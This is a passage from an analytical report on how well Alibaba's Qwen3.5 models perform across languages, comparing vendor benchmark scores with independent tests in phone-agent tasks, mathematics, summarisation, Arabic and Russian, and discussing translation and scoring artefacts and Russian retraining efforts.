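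The new base model also has more total parameters than the old one, which may have helped it store more facts in other languages. But size alone doesn't explain the narrower gap well, since DeepSeek-V3.2 and K2 are both larger than Qwen3.5 and had gaps between MMLU and MMMLU of 4.9 and 5.1 points. Of the five base models, Qwen3 had the widest gap and Qwen3.5 the narrowest.

The contrast is even sharper in mathematics. Qwen3.5 scored 2.0 to 3.2 points lower than Qwen3-Max-Thinking on all four English contest sets that Alibaba reported, but 8.6 points higher on the multilingual PolyMATH. Unless formatting problems explain the difference, the model got better at solving problems in other languages without getting better at mathematics.

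Some English scores rose more than any multilingual score. Between the base models, MMLU-Pro went from 67.73 to 76.01 and SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, from 42.84 to 57.96. INCLUDE rose by 4.01 points and Nova by 1.03. The tests contain different questions, so these results can't show whether English or the other languages improved more. But they show that Qwen3.5 gained a lot of general knowledge, which probably lifted its multilingual scores as well.

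The averages also don't show which languages improved. The 6.2-point rise on MMLU-ProX is a total of about 180 points across 29 languages, so gains of 40 points each in Yoruba, Zulu and Wolof would account for two-thirds of it. On MMMLU, a 30-point gain in Yoruba would account for almost half the rise between the base models. Either result would be a success for the expansion, but speakers of the other languages would have noticed much less change.

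INCLUDE helps to rule out the most extreme version of this. All 44 of its languages were on Qwen3's list, so the gains of 4.0 points for the base model and 3.3 points for the post-trained model must have come from languages Alibaba already supported. For those languages, more or better text probably mattered more than the longer list.

### The mid-sized models

Qwen published the same eight scores for three smaller Qwen3.5 models, alongside the largest open-weight model of the previous generation.

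| Benchmark | Qwen3-235B-A22B | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MMMLU | 83.4 | 86.7 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| MMLU-ProX | 77.9 | 82.2 | 82.2 | 81.0 |
| NOVA-63 | 55.4 | 58.6 | 58.1 | 57.1 |
| INCLUDE | 81.0 | 82.8 | 81.6 | 79.7 |
| Global PIQA | 85.7 | 88.4 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| PolyMATH | 60.1 | 68.9 | 71.2 | 64.4 |
| WMT24++ | 75.8 | 78.3 | 77.6 | 76.3 |
| MAXIFE | 83.2 | 87.9 | 88.0 | 86.6 |

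The 27B model beat Qwen3-235B-A22B on every test with less than an eighth of its parameters, though it is dense and so uses more parameters per token. The 35B-A3B model, which activates only 3 billion parameters per token, scored higher than the old model on seven of the eight tests and lower on INCLUDE. The cross-lingual gap between MMLU-Pro and MMLU-ProX was 6.5 points for the old model and between 3.9 and 4.5 for the new ones, so the improvement isn't confined to the largest model.

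Model size still matters for local knowledge. The 27B model scores 4.0 points lower than the 397B model on INCLUDE, the largest drop on any of the eight tests, but only 0.2 points lower on MAXIFE. A small model can apparently learn to follow instructions in many languages, but it has less room to store facts about each country's laws and history. The drop would probably be larger for the models with 9 billion parameters or fewer, and largest for facts that appear rarely in the training text.

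## Independent tests in widely spoken languages

Alibaba's multilingual averages don't show how well Qwen3.5 works in any particular language. Outside researchers have tested it on phone tasks, school mathematics, news summaries and Arabic exams, mostly in languages with tens of millions of speakers or more. Qwen3 already listed all of these languages as supported, so the results don't show how well Qwen3.5 handles the 82 languages and dialects it added.

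### Phone tasks in eleven languages

Most multilingual tests ask a question and check the answer. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can carry out tasks for a user who writes in a language other than English. The team at Meta started from GAIA2, an English test in which a model operates a simulated phone containing an invented person's emails, contacts and calendar. In one task, the model has to save 13 apartments, work out their average price and email a broker.

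The test has 640 tasks per language, 160 in each of four groups: search (finding information), execution (carrying out several steps), adaptability (reacting when circumstances change) and ambiguity (noticing that a request is unclear and asking about it). Google's Gemma 4 31B translated the requests, the contents of the phone and the expected answers into ten languages. If a request names a calendar event, the name has to match the one in the calendar, so the team built a glossary of recurring names and used it throughout.

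A program then compares the changes the model made on the phone with a list of correct changes, so a model that sends one extra email fails the task. An AI judge, gpt-oss-120b, checks only free text, such as the wording of a message. The team compared the judge's verdicts with human ones on 153 recorded attempts that depended on such text. Agreement ranged from 0.89 in Turkish to 0.97 in English and Mandarin, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

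The table gives the percentage of tasks that four Qwen3.5 models solved in a single attempt.

| Language | 35B-A3B | 122B-A10B | 27B | 397B-A17B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 17.8 | 19.7 | 27.5 | 31.6 |
| Italian | 10.2 | 14.2 | 20.3 | 23.9 |
| Spanish | 13.9 | 15.5 | 22.5 | 23.1 |
| Portuguese | 11.2 | 14.4 | 19.4 | 23.0 |
| French | 12.5 | 14.5 | 21.4 | 22.5 |
| Indonesian | 14.7 | 14.8 | 19.2 | 21.6 |
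| German | 11.6 | 13.1 | 18.9 | 21.1 |
| Turkish | 7.8 | 9.8 | 13.6 | 17.7 |
| Mandarin | 7.7 | 11.9 | 15.9 | 16.2 |
| Japanese | 4.7 | 7.0 | 12.5 | 10.0 |
| Hindi | 3.0 | 6.6 | 7.3 | 9.2 |

The largest model solved about three-quarters as many tasks in Italian as in English, but less than a third as many in Japanese and Hindi. Its Mandarin score was about half its English score, even though Chinese is one of the two languages Alibaba singled out when describing the training data. A shortage of training text therefore can't explain the whole gap.

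The gap is also much wider than in Alibaba's exam results. On MMLU-ProX, the same model's average was 3.1 points below its English score. Here its average in the ten other languages was 12.8 points below English, so it solved 40 percent fewer tasks.

Exams may miss the kinds of mistakes that matter in phone tasks. Caciolai and colleagues examined which checks three stronger agents (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Kimi 2.6) failed more often in other languages than in English. Nearly all the extra failures came from making the wrong number of changes on the phone or sending an unacceptable reply. Errors in numbers and categories were about as common as in English. The team didn't repeat this analysis for Qwen3.5.

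Giving the largest Qwen3.5 model more time to reason didn't help. In a rerun at a higher reasoning setting, its scores stayed within about two points of the original scores in each group of tasks.

The study's main results cover Qwen3.6, the generation after Qwen3.5, and count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. By that more generous measure, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 56.6 percent in English and 38.2 percent in the other languages, the widest gap among seven agents. Qwen3.6-27B scored 62.2 percent in English and 50.2 percent in the other languages, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 82.7 and 73.6 percent.

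### How much of the gap comes from the test itself

Some of the translations changed the task. In one request, the user wanted events whose titles begin with "Research", but the Spanish, Chinese and Japanese versions used words for job titles. The agent searched by job and found nothing. In another, the user told the agent to delete "my contact from the US" from a phone with two such contacts. In English, the singular "contact" shows that the user meant only one, and the agent asked which. Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian don't have to mark the singular, and in those languages the agent deleted both.

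The judging had faults too. The AI judge once rejected a correct Spanish reply for a misspelling it didn't contain. The program that counts changes penalises harmless corrections. If an agent leaves a guest off a calendar event, then deletes the event and recreates it correctly, it fails for making too many changes.

To estimate how much these problems matter, the team used AI agents to examine a sample of failures by Claude Opus 4.7 and compare them with successful English attempts at the same tasks. They attributed 55 percent of the cross-lingual gap to the model, 35 percent to translation and 10 percent to judging. Linguists agreed with 128 of the 140 verdicts they reviewed, but in Japanese they agreed with only 15 of 22 and attributed several failures to the translation instead of the model.

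These shares apply only to Claude Opus 4.7, and Qwen3.5's could be quite different. The team also estimated that translation errors made 6.4 percent of the translated tasks impossible. If those tasks were of typical difficulty, they would account for about 2 of the 12.8 points that the largest Qwen3.5 model lost. The true figure is probably higher, because Claude reliably solved most of those tasks in English, so they were probably easier than average. A clumsy translation that leaves a task possible may also mislead a weaker model more often.

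Another experiment measured how translation quality affects a Qwen model. Qwen3.6-27B, a weaker translator than Gemma, translated the same tasks again. As the agent, it solved 28.9 percent of them using its own translations, down from 32.7 percent with Gemma's. Gemma's score fell by about as much with Qwen's translations, so neither model benefited from working with its own translations. Better translations than Gemma's might raise scores further, but the gain would have to be large to bring Japanese or Hindi level with English.

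### The effect of model size

Caciolai and colleagues conclude that larger models don't close the gap, but the following calculations from their scores show that this depends partly on how the gap is measured.

| | 35B-A3B | 122B-A10B | 27B | 397B-A17B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 17.8 | 19.7 | 27.5 | 31.6 |
| Average of the ten other languages | 9.7 | 12.2 | 17.1 | 18.8 |
| Gap in points | 8.1 | 7.5 | 10.4 | 12.8 |
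| Average as a share of English | 55% | 62% | 62% | 60% |
| English odds ÷ odds in the other languages | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

From the 35B model to the 397B model, English gains almost 5 points more than the other languages. But the other languages' scores rise from 55 to 60 percent of the English score, with all of that rise between the 35B and 122B models. The last row uses odds, the chance of solving a task divided by the chance of failing it. The odds are about twice as high in English as in the other languages at every size, so model size seems to make little difference to the gap in this test.

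Total parameter count doesn't reliably predict the scores. The 27B model beats the 122B model in every language and the 397B model in Japanese. It is dense, so all 27 billion of its parameters are active, compared with 10 billion in the 122B model and 17 billion in the 397B model.

In school mathematics, by contrast, larger Qwen3.5 models narrowed the gap. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) builds on GSM-Symbolic, an earlier set of templates made from English word problems, with blanks for names and numbers. The team checked 100 of these templates for errors, translated them into 14 other languages and filled in each one 20 times in every language, which gave 2,000 questions per language. Native speakers corrected the translations and adapted details such as currencies and units. These changes affected the results. In Icelandic, the average scores on raw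 machine translations and corrected ones weren't equivalent to within a percentage point.

The new versions also make it harder for a model to score well by memorizing published questions. Across the models tested, scores were 3.1 points lower on the new versions than on the originals. The drop was largest in Russian, at 5.5 points, and smallest in English, at 1.7, though the English figure has a wide margin of error. Scores on a fixed, well-known mathematics test may therefore overstate models' ability more in Russian than in English.

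With reasoning turned on, Qwen3.5's average in the 14 other languages was 8.2 points below English for the 4B model, 6.7 for the 9B and 3.3 for the 27B. The gap shrank with model size partly because all three models scored about 98 percent in English, so any improvement in the other languages was bound to narrow it. On the phone tasks, English scores had plenty of room to improve.

The ceiling is only part of the explanation. Enevoldsen and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results of 35 language models, 11 of which they ran both with and without reasoning. It estimates how the odds of a correct answer depend on several factors at once, including model size, the number of web pages in the language and the language's structural distance from English, based on features such as word order and case endings. They found that languages with little text are at less of a disadvantage in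 larger models. This effect shrank by about a third but remained clear when they left out every model that scored 90 percent or more in English.

Their coefficients imply that moving to a language with a seventh as many web pages divides the odds of a correct answer by 2.2 for a model with about 7 billion parameters and reasoning off, but by only 1.7 for a model with about 25 billion parameters. A comparable step in structural distance divides the odds by about 1.3 at both sizes.

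This could reconcile the two tests. Most of the languages in the phone test have plenty of text online, so a larger model has little of that disadvantage to make up for. Japanese and Mandarin are structurally far from English, and greater size didn't help with that in the mathematics test. But this explanation is uncertain because Enevoldsen and colleagues left out mixture-of-experts models, which make up three of the four models in the phone test. Languages that are structurally further from English also tend to need more tokens per word, so the two effects are hard to separate.

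An agent operating a phone may also fail because it writes in the script of the user's language. For example, it may search for a name in Chinese characters when the contact list has it in Latin letters. Caciolai and colleagues found that such script problems caused Claude Opus 4.7's failures in 9 percent of the scenarios they examined in Mandarin, Hindi and Japanese. In many cases, the agent had noticed both spellings but still searched for only one. This kind of error doesn't arise in mathematics problems, which don't involve looking anything up.

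Model size mattered most when small models wrote in low-resource languages. In *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization*, Ryu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models 200 English news articles to summarise in 24 other languages. An AI judge scored the summaries out of 5 on four qualities, including relevance (whether a summary picks out the important content).

| Relevance of summaries written directly in the target language | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-9B |
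|---|---:|---:|
| High-resource languages, including Russian | 3.87 | 4.65 |
| Mid-resource languages | 3.23 | 4.45 |
| Low-resource languages | 1.19 | 4.15 |

The 2B model's summaries in low-resource languages scored 1.43 for fluency and were close to useless. The 9B model's summaries were usable, if the AI judge is right. AI judges can be less reliable in such languages, but judging errors alone are unlikely to explain a difference of almost 3 points.

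The small model did somewhat better when it summarised the article in English first and then translated the summary. This raised its relevance score from 1.19 to 1.56 in low-resource languages and from 3.23 to 3.59 in mid-resource ones. The extra step did not improve the 9B model's relevance score.

Ryu and colleagues also decoded each layer of the models to see when text in the target language appeared. In the 2B model, signs of it increased from around layer 20 and rose sharply at layer 23. In the 9B model, the sharp rise came at layer 29. Chinese appeared much earlier in both, which the team attributes to the large amount of Chinese in Qwen's training. For most languages, then, the models convert to the target language in late layers, much as *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* proposes. Invented details and omissions tended to arise at about the same depth.

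### Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 at similar sizes

Alibaba's tables mostly compare models of very different sizes. The mathematics test includes both generations at exactly 4 billion parameters and three other pairs of similar size, all dense models. Scores are percentages of correct answers, and "other" is the average for the 14 languages besides English.

| Qwen3 / Qwen3.5 | Reasoning | English, Qwen3 | English, Qwen3.5 | Other, Qwen3 | Other, Qwen3.5 |
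|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6B / 0.8B | off | 57.0 | 44.8 | 21.1 | 8.2 |
| 4B / 4B | off | 92.8 | 93.7 | 79.8 | 76.9 |
| 4B / 4B | on | 94.8 | 97.5 | 87.1 | 89.3 |
| 8B / 9B | off | 94.3 | 95.2 | 84.4 | 85.4 |
| 8B / 9B | on | 95.5 | 98.0 | 89.4 | 91.2 |
| 32B / 27B | off | 96.1 | 97.9 | 90.5 | 93.5 |
| 32B / 27B | on | 97.5 | 98.0 | 92.8 | 94.7 |

At 4B with reasoning on, Qwen3.5 gained 2.2 points in the other languages and 2.7 in English, so the gap between them barely changed. With reasoning off, it lost 2.9 points in the other languages but gained slightly in English. The 27B model is the clearest success because it beat the larger Qwen3-32B in both rows and narrowed the gap with English.

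Qwen3.5-0.8B, the smallest Qwen3.5 model, answered 8.2 percent of the questions correctly outside English, compared with 21.1 percent for the older and slightly smaller Qwen3-0.6B. With reasoning on, 95 percent of Qwen3.5-0.8B's answers were nearly empty, so the team excluded that run from the statistical analysis.

The smaller Qwen3.5 models did much worse than their Qwen3 predecessors in Marathi, an Indian language with more than 80 million speakers. Qwen3.5-4B scored 66.2 percent in Marathi with reasoning on and 35.7 percent with it off. Qwen3-4B's worst language was Icelandic, at 74.0 and 56.7 percent, so it scored at least that well in Marathi. Qwen3.5-4B was therefore at least 7.8 points worse with reasoning on and 21 points worse with it off, well beyond the sampling error of about 2.3 points for a single language. By the same logic, Qwen3.5-9B scored at least 10 points below Qwen3-8B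 with reasoning on and at least 20 points below it with reasoning off.

Alongside these losses, scores with reasoning on must have risen by an average of about 3 points or more in the other 13 languages between the two 4B models.

The loss in Marathi fits the finding by Dag and colleagues that adding languages can reduce performance in some existing ones, especially in dense models. But the cause is unclear because much else changed between the generations. The new tokenizer is probably not the cause, since it accepts the vowel marks that Marathi shares with Hindi and Nepali. Formatting may also have contributed. The scoring program rejected answers that weren't in a specified box, and across all the models tested, the share of responses that followed this instruction ranged from 94.5 percent in German to 77.1 percent in Marathi.

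Such results are hard to predict without testing. Enevoldsen and colleagues found that the amount of text and the structural distance explained 92 percent of the differences in average difficulty between languages, but only 23 percent of the cases in which a particular model did unexpectedly well or badly in a particular language. When the team left out one language and predicted each model's score in it, the average error was 6.0 points. Testing the model on ten templates in that language cut the error to 4.2 points.

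### Arabic tests written in Arabic

Translated tests show little about local knowledge. *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?* (AlQadi, Alzubaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes QIMMA, a leaderboard made by the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. QIMMA combines more than 52,000 questions from 14 Arabic tests. Over 99 percent of the questions were originally written in Arabic, and the exceptions are two coding tests with instructions translated into Arabic. The subjects include school exams, regional customs, Saudi and Moroccan law, medicine and poetry.

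The team first had two AI models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3, rate each question on ten yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the official answer was correct. Native speakers then reviewed any question that either model scored below seven or on which the two models' scores differed widely. The review removed 436 of about 14,000 questions from ArabicMMLU, a collection of exams. Some of its questions had no correct option, and others contained spelling or grammar errors. In ArabCulture, a test of everyday customs, reviewers found questions that presented national stereotypes as facts.

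The table gives average scores for selected models, with and without the coding tests. Jais-2-70B was built mainly for Arabic.

| Model | All 14 tests | Without coding |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 68.1 | 67.4 |
| Jais-2-70B | 65.8 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.8 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 64.8 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.7 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 58.9 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56.3 | 57.4 |
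| Qwen3-8B | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 33.0 | 36.9 |

The largest Qwen3.5 model has the best overall average of the 46 models in the study, but it leads Jais only because of coding. On the other 12 tests, Jais is 4 points ahead with less than a fifth as many parameters. The two are almost level on PalmX, a test of Islamic and general Arab culture, and on AraTrust, which covers safety and ethics. On ArabCulture, Jais scores 83.2 and Qwen3.5 scores 61.8.

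Jais also leads by 15 points on ArabLegalQA, where models write answers about Saudi law, but that result means little. The test measures how closely an answer resembles a reference answer, and Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 66.6 on it while the 397B model scored 54.9. The smallest model is unlikely to know Saudi law best, so the test probably rewards answers worded like the reference.

Qwen3.5-9B scored 17 points higher than Qwen3-8B in Arabic, but most of the gap is probably due to the scoring method rather than better Arabic. On most multiple-choice questions, the program calculates the probability the model assigns to each option and counts the most probable one as its answer, without having the model write anything. A model trained to reason before answering may score badly under this method, even on questions it would get right if it could reason first.

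Qwen3-8B seems to have done so. It scored 24.5 on 3LM STEM, a set of science questions, which is about what guessing among four options would give. Its base model scored 85.0, and post-training is unlikely to have erased that much knowledge. The older Qwen2.5-7B also beat Qwen3-8B by almost 10 points overall.

Base models offer a fairer comparison between generations because none of them has been trained to reason before answering. Qwen3.5-4B-Base beat Qwen3-8B-Base, a model twice its size, on 3LM STEM (87.3 to 85.0), PalmX (71.6 to 68.6) and AraTrust (85.4 to 81.0). It was well behind on ArabCulture (31.6 to 48.9) and on GAT, a Saudi aptitude test (45.5 to 55.6). Qwen3.5's pretraining therefore seems to have given a smaller model more Arabic exam knowledge, but the results are mixed for regional customs and worse for aptitude questions.

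## How well the models work in Russian

Russian was already on Qwen3's published list of 119 languages and dialects, so Russian results can't show whether Qwen3.5 handles the languages it added. Qwen3 was also good at Russian. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-32B scored 0.777 on the English version of IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and 0.770 on a Russian adaptation.

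Russian was already well supported when Alibaba added 82 other languages and dialects, so it can show how such a language fared during the expansion. The smaller Qwen3.5 models got worse in Marathi, so performance in Russian could have fallen too. Russian companies and researchers have also built their own tests, with questions on Russian law, literature and slang that translated exams leave out.

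### How MERA works

The best-known of these tests is MERA, run by the AI Alliance, a Russian association of technology companies and researchers. Fenogenova, Chervyakov and colleagues (2024) introduced it in the paper *MERA* with 21 tasks covering 10 skills. Every model gets the same instructions, sometimes with a few worked examples. The organisers keep the answers to the scored tasks private, so models are less likely to have learned them in training.

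MERA's older text test has 15 scored tasks, including questions from the Russian school-leaving exam, quiz questions, arithmetic and coding. The overall score is a plain average of the 15 task scores. If a task has two or three measures, its score is their average.

Strong models score close to the maximum on parts of this test. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, a large reasoning model from the previous generation, scored 0.95 or more on six of the 15 tasks. MERA (2026) therefore launched a new version, Text 2.0, on 1 September. It has 12 new tests in four categories, with private questions.

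| Category | What the three tests cover |
|---|---|
| People and communication | Riddles; humour; character traits |
| Russian culture | Regional vocabulary; correcting real texts without changing their meaning or style; memes, slang, films, songs and folklore |
| Agent skills | Following many instructions at once; producing structured output; choosing and calling tools |
| Reasoning | Words that can have opposite meanings; logic problems; ambiguous references |

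Each category's score is the geometric mean of its test scores, which a single bad result lowers more than it would an ordinary average. A model that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has an average of 0.70 but a geometric mean of 0.62. So a model that corrects Russian texts well but does very badly on slang would lose much of its score for culture.

The culture category would be a good test of Qwen's claim of cultural understanding. The launch announcement says the team has evaluated several current models but gives no scores.

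The AI Alliance also opened a leaderboard for reasoning in Russian in July, as MERA's *The AI Alliance has launched an open leaderboard* (2026) describes. Most of its problems are olympiad mathematics, including 724 translated into Russian from a US competition, so a high score would mainly show mathematical ability. T-Bank, a Russian bank, created one of the four problem sets and may have a stake in the rankings because it also develops language models.

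### Text scores before and after Qwen3.5

MERA doesn't seem to have published a Qwen3.5 result on the older text test, but it tested the large Qwen3 model in March 2026 and two Qwen3.6 models in May. The scores in the table come from MERA's *Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507* (2026), MERA's *Qwen3.6-27B* (2026) and the matching page for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The F1 scores give partial credit for overlapping words.

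| | Qwen3-235B-A22B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Overall score | 0.795 | 0.792 | 0.790 |
| School-leaving exam | 0.686 | 0.670 | 0.667 |
| Quiz questions (F1) | 0.472 | 0.427 | 0.389 |
| Questions that combine several facts (F1) | 0.506 | 0.598 | 0.617 |
| Cause and effect | 0.822 | 0.900 | 0.904 |
| MaMuRAMu, an exam in Russian with hidden answers | 0.894 | 0.887 | 0.887 |
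| ruMMLU, a translated exam (not in the overall score) | 0.861 | 0.872 | 0.886 |

The three overall scores are nearly equal, although Qwen3.6-27B has less than an eighth of the old model's parameters. The old model did better on quiz questions, which depend on remembering facts, and the new ones did better at combining information. In Alibaba's own results, the smaller Qwen3.5 models similarly lost the most on INCLUDE, the test of local knowledge.

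The new models also improved on the translated exam but not on the Russian one with hidden answers. The differences are only one to three points, so they may not mean much.

A quirk in the scoring probably matters more than the 0.005 gap between first and last place. On a set of school science questions, Qwen3.6-27B answered 98.9 percent correctly but got only 0.793 on macro F1, which averages a score for each of the four possible answers. That is almost exactly four-fifths of what it should have been, probably because the model at least once gave an answer that wasn't one of the four options, and the software counted this as a fifth option with a score of zero.

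The same thing seems to have happened on a three-option task, where its macro F1 was about a quarter too low. Without these two penalties, Qwen3.6-27B would score about 0.80 overall and lead the other two.

Ranks are even less stable. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was ninth on 14 May 2026 with 0.792. On 16 August, the older Qwen3 model was ninth with 0.795 and Qwen3.6-27B was twelfth. That day, the Qwen3 model was 235th on the cause-and-effect task, well below what its other results suggest, so the prompt or answer format may have lowered its score.

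A Qwen3.5 model of similar size would probably score close to these three. This is a guess based on the generations before and after it, and Alibaba may have changed the share of Russian text in either one.

### Farming and medicine

MERA has tested a Qwen3.5 model on its industrial benchmark, which covers agriculture and medicine. MERA's *Qwen3.5-122B-A10B* (2026) gives the results of a run submitted on 6 May. The other rows come from MERA's pages for Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

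| Model | Agriculture | Medicine |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.600 | 0.733 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking | 0.627 | 0.844 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 | 0.662 | 0.844 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0.669 | 0.801 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.646 | 0.858 |

In MERA's rankings, the Qwen3.5 model was second in agriculture and tenth in medicine on 31 May 2026. By 20 June it had fallen to third and eleventh, though its scores had not changed. The large Qwen3 model was third in both fields on 13 May. On 4 June it was fourth in agriculture and second in medicine.

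Compared with that model, Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.7 points higher in agriculture and 4.3 points lower in medicine. It is also smaller, with about half as many parameters in total and 10 billion used per token instead of 22 billion, so the lower score doesn't show that Alibaba made its models worse at Russian medicine. Within the Qwen3 generation, the 235B model beat the 32B model by 11 points in medicine, though it also had later post-training.

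A comparison between generations isolates the effect of the newer generation only if both models are the same size and run with the same settings. The multilingual mathematics test includes such a pair at 4 billion parameters, but MERA's industrial results don't.

Size doesn't fully explain the scores either, since Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is much smaller and had the best medicine score. Settings may also have affected the results. The Qwen3.5 run included a general instruction in Russian to write only the answer, with no explanation, while the pages for the large Qwen3 model and the Qwen3.6 model list no such instruction. This instruction may have led Qwen3.5 to reason less carefully or format some answers differently.

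### Yandex's test of Russian knowledge

In November 2026, the Russian technology company Yandex released a base model with 80 billion parameters. Its report, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), compares the model with several others, including Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base. Yandex ran all the tests itself and created most of the Russian ones, so the results may favor its own model.

Yandex took the short factual questions in WikiWebFacts from users' searches and from encyclopedia articles that often appeared in its search results. One question is which character in Turgenev's *Fathers and Sons* believes that nobody can live without principles. HardMultiQA has harder questions, which editors wrote after looking at what people ask Yandex's assistant, Alice. The EduBench tests use school and university assignments that people had given Alice, and ExpertFactsQA covers medicine and law.

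The table gives percentages, with each model's total parameters in the heading. All the tests are in Russian except TriviaQA.

| Test | Qwen3.5 (35B) | GLM-4.5-Air (106B) | Nemotron-3-Super (120B) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284B) | Yandex (80B) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WikiWebFacts | 62.4 | 70.2 | 72.8 | 83.2 | 86.5 |
| HardMultiQA | 47.2 | 48.6 | 54.5 | 65.4 | 67.9 |
| Russian language | 42.9 | 39.0 | 44.0 | 67.7 | 74.2 |
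| Literature | 51.8 | 51.4 | 55.8 | 69.1 | 73.8 |
| History | 65.9 | 62.8 | 70.2 | 76.9 | 82.0 |
| English as a school subject | 71.7 | 67.2 | 71.3 | 82.9 | 76.1 |
| School mathematics | 80.0 | 56.9 | 69.7 | 76.3 | 79.3 |
| Medicine | 59.0 | 50.6 | 42.3 | 60.7 | 63.6 |
| Law | 27.9 | 22.5 | 24.3 | 40.5 | 49.6 |
| School-leaving exam | 84.7 | 77.8 | 84.3 | 90.3 | 90.5 |
| TriviaQA (English) | 71.4 | 83.5 | 89.8 | 89.4 | 79.0 |

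Qwen3.5 had the best score in school mathematics, so it evidently understands problems written in Russian. It did far worse on schoolwork about the Russian language itself, and it answered only about a quarter of the law questions correctly. Its main weakness seems to be limited knowledge of Russia and the finer points of Russian, rather than poor basic comprehension.

Part of this is probably due to size, since Qwen3.5 also came last on the English trivia test. But it was only 7.6 points behind Yandex's model there, compared with 24.1 on WikiWebFacts. Size would probably have hurt it about equally in both languages, so most of the Russian gap must have another cause, such as the choice of training text.

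Qwen3.5 doesn't look unusually weak in Russian for a foreign model of its size. It beat GLM-4.5-Air, which has three times as many parameters, in every school and expert subject in the table. It also beat Nemotron-3-Super in medicine, law, English and mathematics. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much better at Russian facts, but it has eight times as many parameters.

Some of Yandex's lead may come from how it chose the questions. Yandex runs a search engine and an assistant, so it can draw on the same popular topics for its tests and its training data. For EduBench, Yandex searched its training text for the questions and answers and removed any matches, but this doesn't remove other pages on the same topics.

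The medicine and law tests may even put Yandex at a disadvantage, because it prioritized topics where its current model made significant errors. A second expert answered each question without seeing the first expert's answer, and a third settled disagreements. This process corrected about 20 percent of the original annotations. Yandex has released WikiWebFacts and HardMultiQA, so outsiders can repeat those two comparisons.

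An experiment in the same report shows how much the choice of training text matters. Yandex trained a trial model on 2 trillion tokens of its older data, and it scored 51.2 percent on HardMultiQA and 38.0 percent in law, both higher than Qwen3.5's scores. Alibaba had trained even the earlier Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens. When Yandex switched to its new data and changed nothing else, the trial model's scores rose to 56.1 and 44.7 percent. A developer that wants a model to know Russian law apparently needs to seek out text about it, and there is no sign that Alibaba did.

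These results apply to a mid-sized base model. The 397B Qwen3.5 model should know many more Russian facts, but Yandex didn't test it.

### Why Russian companies retrained Qwen3

Yandex built on Qwen3 before it trained a model from scratch. In October 2025 it introduced Alice AI LLM 235B, made by continuing to pretrain Qwen3-235B-A22B on several trillion more tokens, with an emphasis on Russian. This saved much of the cost of pretraining a large model and let Yandex concentrate on what Qwen3 lacked.

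The base version scored 86.2 percent on WikiWebFacts, 71.1 in Russian language and 46.5 in law. Yandex's comparison leaves out the original Qwen3-235B, so it isn't clear how much the retraining contributed to these scores. Qwen3.5-35B is a poor substitute because it is much smaller. Still, the retrained model's lead over it was 23.8 points on WikiWebFacts and only 12.6 on English trivia, which suggests the extra Russian text helped.

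T-Tech, T-Bank's technology arm, retrained the smaller Qwen3-32B and published both versions' scores. Its paper, *T-pro 2.0* (2026), gives two main reasons for the retraining. Most strong Russian models were closed, and the open ones were typically small adaptations of multilingual models. Qwen3 also split Russian words into too many tokens, which made it slower and more expensive to run.

The team first replaced 34,000 rarely used tokenizer entries with Cyrillic ones, which kept the vocabulary the same size and cut the average for eight languages written in Cyrillic from 3.63 to 2.71 tokens per word. To teach the model the new entries, the team then trained it on 40 billion tokens of instructions and answers, 49 percent in Russian and 36 percent in English. The larger Qwen3-235B had generated the answers.

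The team next trained T-pro on about 500,000 filtered examples of good answers. In the last stage, T-pro wrote 16 answers to each of 100,000 instructions. A second model scored them, and the team trained T-pro to prefer the best answer to each instruction over the worst.

The table compares the result with the original. All scores are out of 100, and the dialogue and mathematics scores are with reasoning on.

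| Test | Qwen3-32B | T-pro 2.0 |
|---|---:|---:|
| MERA, text | 58.2 | 66.0 |
| MaMuRAMu | 83.3 | 85.1 |
| ruMMLU-Pro | 67.7 | 69.7 |
| Arena Hard Ru (dialogue) | 84.0 | 91.1 |
| WildChat Hard Ru (dialogue) | 59.6 | 72.6 |
| T-Math (Russian olympiad problems) | 52.9 | 54.1 |
| ruAIME 2024 (translated contest problems) | 70.6 | 70.4 |

Retraining helped most in conversation and on MERA. It added about two points on the exams and made hardly any difference in mathematics, where Qwen3 was already strong in Russian. T-Tech ran MERA without reasoning, so its scores aren't comparable with the later Qwen models' scores of about 0.79.

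The dialogue gains may be somewhat inflated. A DeepSeek model judged the conversations, and some of the answers T-pro was trained on came from an earlier DeepSeek model, so the judge may have scored DeepSeek-like answers higher. The MERA gain doesn't have this problem.

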